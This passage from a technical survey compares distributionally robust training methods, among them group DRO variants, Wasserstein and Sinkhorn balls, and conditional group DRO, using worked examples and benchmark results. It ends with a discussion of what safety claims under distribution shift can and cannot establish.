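Here ν is a reference distribution that the user chooses, and P ⊗ ν is the distribution of pairs whose members are drawn independently from P and ν. The number κ sets how strongly the plan must resemble P ⊗ ν. The method subtracts λ times this distance from the adversary's objective instead of fixing a radius.

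The resulting worst case is easiest to describe for KL. For each training example z, the adversary considers candidates z′ drawn from ν and weights them in proportion to

exp((ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′))/(λκ)).

A candidate's weight rises with its loss and falls with its distance from the original photograph. Let λ = 1 and κ = 0.1, and suppose ν makes three candidates equally likely. The original has a loss of 0.1, a similar photograph at distance 0.5 has a loss of 0.9, and a very different one at distance 5 has a loss of 3. The similar photograph gets about 20 times as much weight as the original, and the very different one gets less than a billionth of the original's weight.

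Yang and colleagues motivate their method with a face detector whose training data exclude minority groups. The Sinkhorn formula can allow for those groups, but only if ν produces realistic faces from them. Adding random noise to existing photographs won't produce such faces. Absolute continuity is still required, but with respect to ν instead of P, so the user has to decide in advance which unseen cases are possible.

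### A ball around each group

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, keep group DRO's mixtures but allow each group's distribution to change as well. Their uncertainty set is

𝒬 = { Σ_g q_g Q_g : W_∞(Q_g, P_g) ≤ ρ_g for every g },

where the weights q_g are non-negative and sum to one. The distance W_∞ limits how far any of the mass may move, where W₁ limits the average. A group of rooftop photographs beyond the radius is therefore excluded however rare it is.

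They measure distance between the network's last-layer features, h(x), and make any change of label infinitely expensive. For a fixed model, the adversary can treat each example separately and look for the highest loss within its radius. Training minimises

max_g E_{P_g}[ sup_{‖h′ − h(x)‖ ≤ ρ_g} ℓ(θ; h′, y) ].

This is an upper bound on the worst case over 𝒬, because some feature vectors h′ may not correspond to any possible photograph. To a first approximation, the inner supremum adds ρ_g times the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the features. This term penalises models whose loss changes quickly near the training data.

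The radius is proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. In Waterbirds, the smallest group's radius is about eight times the largest group's. The algorithm moves each example's features by one gradient step, then updates the group weights and parameters as in group DRO. The convergence proof again assumes that the loss is convex, and also that the features stay fixed during training.

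Jo and colleagues made the smallest group differ between training and test in three datasets. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test set. In CelebA, the blond men wore glasses only in the test set. In Coloured MNIST, where a digit's colour is a misleading clue to its label, they rotated one group's test digits by 90 degrees. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

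| Dataset | Group DRO, original test | Group DRO, changed group | Ball around each group, original test | Ball around each group, changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | 94.1 | 91.7 | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 59.8 | 90.4 | 72.1 |
| Coloured MNIST | 73.1 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

The original Waterbirds dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds, so the table uses results with corrected labels. A quarter of the Coloured MNIST labels are randomly flipped, so even a classifier that recognises every digit would score about 75%.

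The ball reduced the loss of accuracy from 2.4 to 1.4 points on Waterbirds and from 29.5 to 18.3 points on CelebA. Group DRO's CelebA result is close to what Shen and colleagues found on a similar test. On Coloured MNIST, group DRO's results varied by 8.2 points between runs, more than the 5.9-point difference between the methods.

These tests are milder than they may seem. Only the smallest group changed, so the networks could still learn about seabirds from photographs of them on water, and about glasses from other people in CelebA. The rotated digits are the only clearly unfamiliar inputs. The accuracies also don't show that the new examples were inside the ball. Because the network learns its features during training, it is hard to tell from a radius in feature space which photographs the guarantee covers.

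*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses W₁ balls and also takes the worst mixture of groups. For neural networks, it replaces the radius with a penalty. The adversary moves each training example z to the point z′ that maximises ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′). The algorithm approximates this point with 100 gradient steps.

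They tested the method on the Adult census data, with six groups defined by race and income. The training sets had equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test sets kept the natural proportions. Over ten trials, the new method's worst-group accuracy averaged 61.3%, compared with 56.1% for group DRO and 8.2% for ERM. A Wasserstein method without groups reached only 2.9%, so allowing probability mass to move did not remove the need for groups in this test. The new method beat group DRO by about five points, but its own results varied by about six points between trials.

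In a second test, Konti and colleagues varied the ratio of more educated to less educated people from 90:10 to 10:90. Their method's worst-group accuracy stayed at 60% to 63%, while group DRO's was around 40% to 45%. Oddly, group DRO did worse on all these mixtures than on the natural distribution, which also mixes the two education bands.

Both tests changed the proportions of education levels that were already in the training data. The support appears to have stayed the same, so reweighting inside each group could in principle have represented the shift. The experiments give evidence for allowing changes within groups, but they don't test whether moving examples helps with unseen cases.

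### Using unlabelled inputs from the target

A ball is a guess about the future inputs, but sometimes those inputs are available and only their labels are missing, as when a hospital has records of new patients but no diagnoses yet. *Statistical Inference for Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such inputs to make the uncertainty set more specific.

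Their method, conditional group DRO, fixes the distribution of inputs at the target's, Q_X, and lets the adversary choose only how labels depend on inputs. The objective is

min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g E_{x∼Q_X} E_{y∼P_g(y|x)}[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

where P_g(y|x) is the label distribution for input x in source g. If every source has the same input distribution as the target, this is ordinary group DRO.

For example, suppose 20% of patients with a cough have pneumonia at hospital A and 60% at hospital B, while for patients with a fever the rates are 50% at A and 30% at B. Weighting the hospitals equally gives 40% for both symptoms, so a new hospital with those rates is in the set. A hospital with rates of 60% for cough and 50% for fever is not in the set, although each rate occurs at one of the sources. The cough rate would require all the weight on B, and the fever rate would require all of it on A.

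The method also requires absolute continuity. Guo and colleagues fit a model of the label probabilities at each source, apply it to the target's inputs, and correct its errors using reweighted source data. The weights are density ratios between the target's inputs and each source's, so every source must cover all the target's inputs. If a symptom occurs at the new hospital but never at hospital A, the condition fails even if the symptom also occurs at hospital B, because there are no data on how often hospital A's patients with that symptom would have pneumonia.

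In a simulation with two sources, conditional group DRO had a lower worst-case loss than both group DRO and ERM at every mixture of the sources. The worst case was taken over conditional group DRO's own uncertainty set, so the comparison favoured that method. The result still shows that group DRO can optimise for the wrong input distribution when the right one is known.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* goes further by allowing the target to lie in a different space from the training data. In a pandemic, for example, a policymaker might have data on a social network but not on the network of contacts through which the disease spreads. Because there is no natural way to measure how far a point in one network is from a point in the other, the method uses the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares distances within one space to distances within the other.

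Group DRO with groups of equal size n is a special case. Suppose the source has n points, all 1 unit apart, and training examples are 1 unit apart if they share a group and 2 units apart otherwise. With a radius of zero, the adversary must match the source's distances exactly, so it can choose only a whole group. Computing the general worst case is NP-hard, so the method solves an approximation. It also requires the loss at every possible target point, which would be unknown for an unfamiliar group without labels.

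### When the same inputs get different labels

Group DRO can fail under a shift that satisfies absolute continuity. Suppose a model predicts from job and education whether someone has a high income, and the groups are regions. For people with a certain job and education, the model predicts a 90% probability of a high income, and 90% of them do have high incomes in every training region. Its average loss on them is 0.325 in each region, and therefore on every mixture of regions. If only 30% of such people have high incomes where the model is used, its average loss on them rises to 1.64.

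Both outcomes occur in training, with density ratios of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 for high incomes and 0.7/0.1 = 7 for the rest, so Q ≪ P holds. But no mixture of groups that all have a high-income rate of 90% can have a rate of 30%. The balls of Jo and colleagues also exclude this shift, because they don't include changes of label.

A chi-squared ball of radius 4 would include this shift. But that ball allows the share of people without high incomes to be anything from 0 to 70%, and the best model for that range gives both outcomes a probability of one half. Its loss is 0.69 for either outcome, but its predictions are useless. Better protection requires information about how the labels might change, such as the cost of living in each region.

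Such changes may be common. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), which introduced the WhyShift benchmark, examined 169 pairs of training and target data, all tabular. In 80% of them, the main difference was in the distribution of labels given the inputs. Existing methods for handling shifts gave no consistent gains.

The 80% figure should not be applied to image recognition without further evidence. A table often leaves out factors that affect the outcome, and when those factors differ between places, the same recorded inputs lead to different labels. But a photograph of a duck usually shows everything needed to label it as a duck. For decisions based on records, such as lending or assessing medical risk, the result is a serious objection to assuming by default that only group proportions change.

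### What a safety claim has to establish

A developer who claims that worst-case training makes a system safe in new situations has to say which distributions the worst case covers and why those include the new situations. Low risk on every held-out group is good evidence that a change in group proportions won't cause a failure, but it is not evidence about night-time photographs, a new group or new relationships between inputs and labels.

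A developer may be able to use unlabelled data from deployment to detect that inputs have moved away from the training data, and can then restrict the system's use or have people check its decisions. But the developer can't tell from these data alone whether familiar inputs now have different labels. As Guo and colleagues note, the target's label distribution can't be identified from its inputs without further assumptions.

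Labelled cases from the new situation can test a model directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 600 randomly chosen cases are enough to say with 95% confidence that a fixed model's true error rate there is at most five percentage points above the observed rate. This holds for any type of shift, but only while the situation stays the same. No such sample exists for a situation that nobody has encountered yet, so the safety claim depends on the assumptions that define the uncertainty set.
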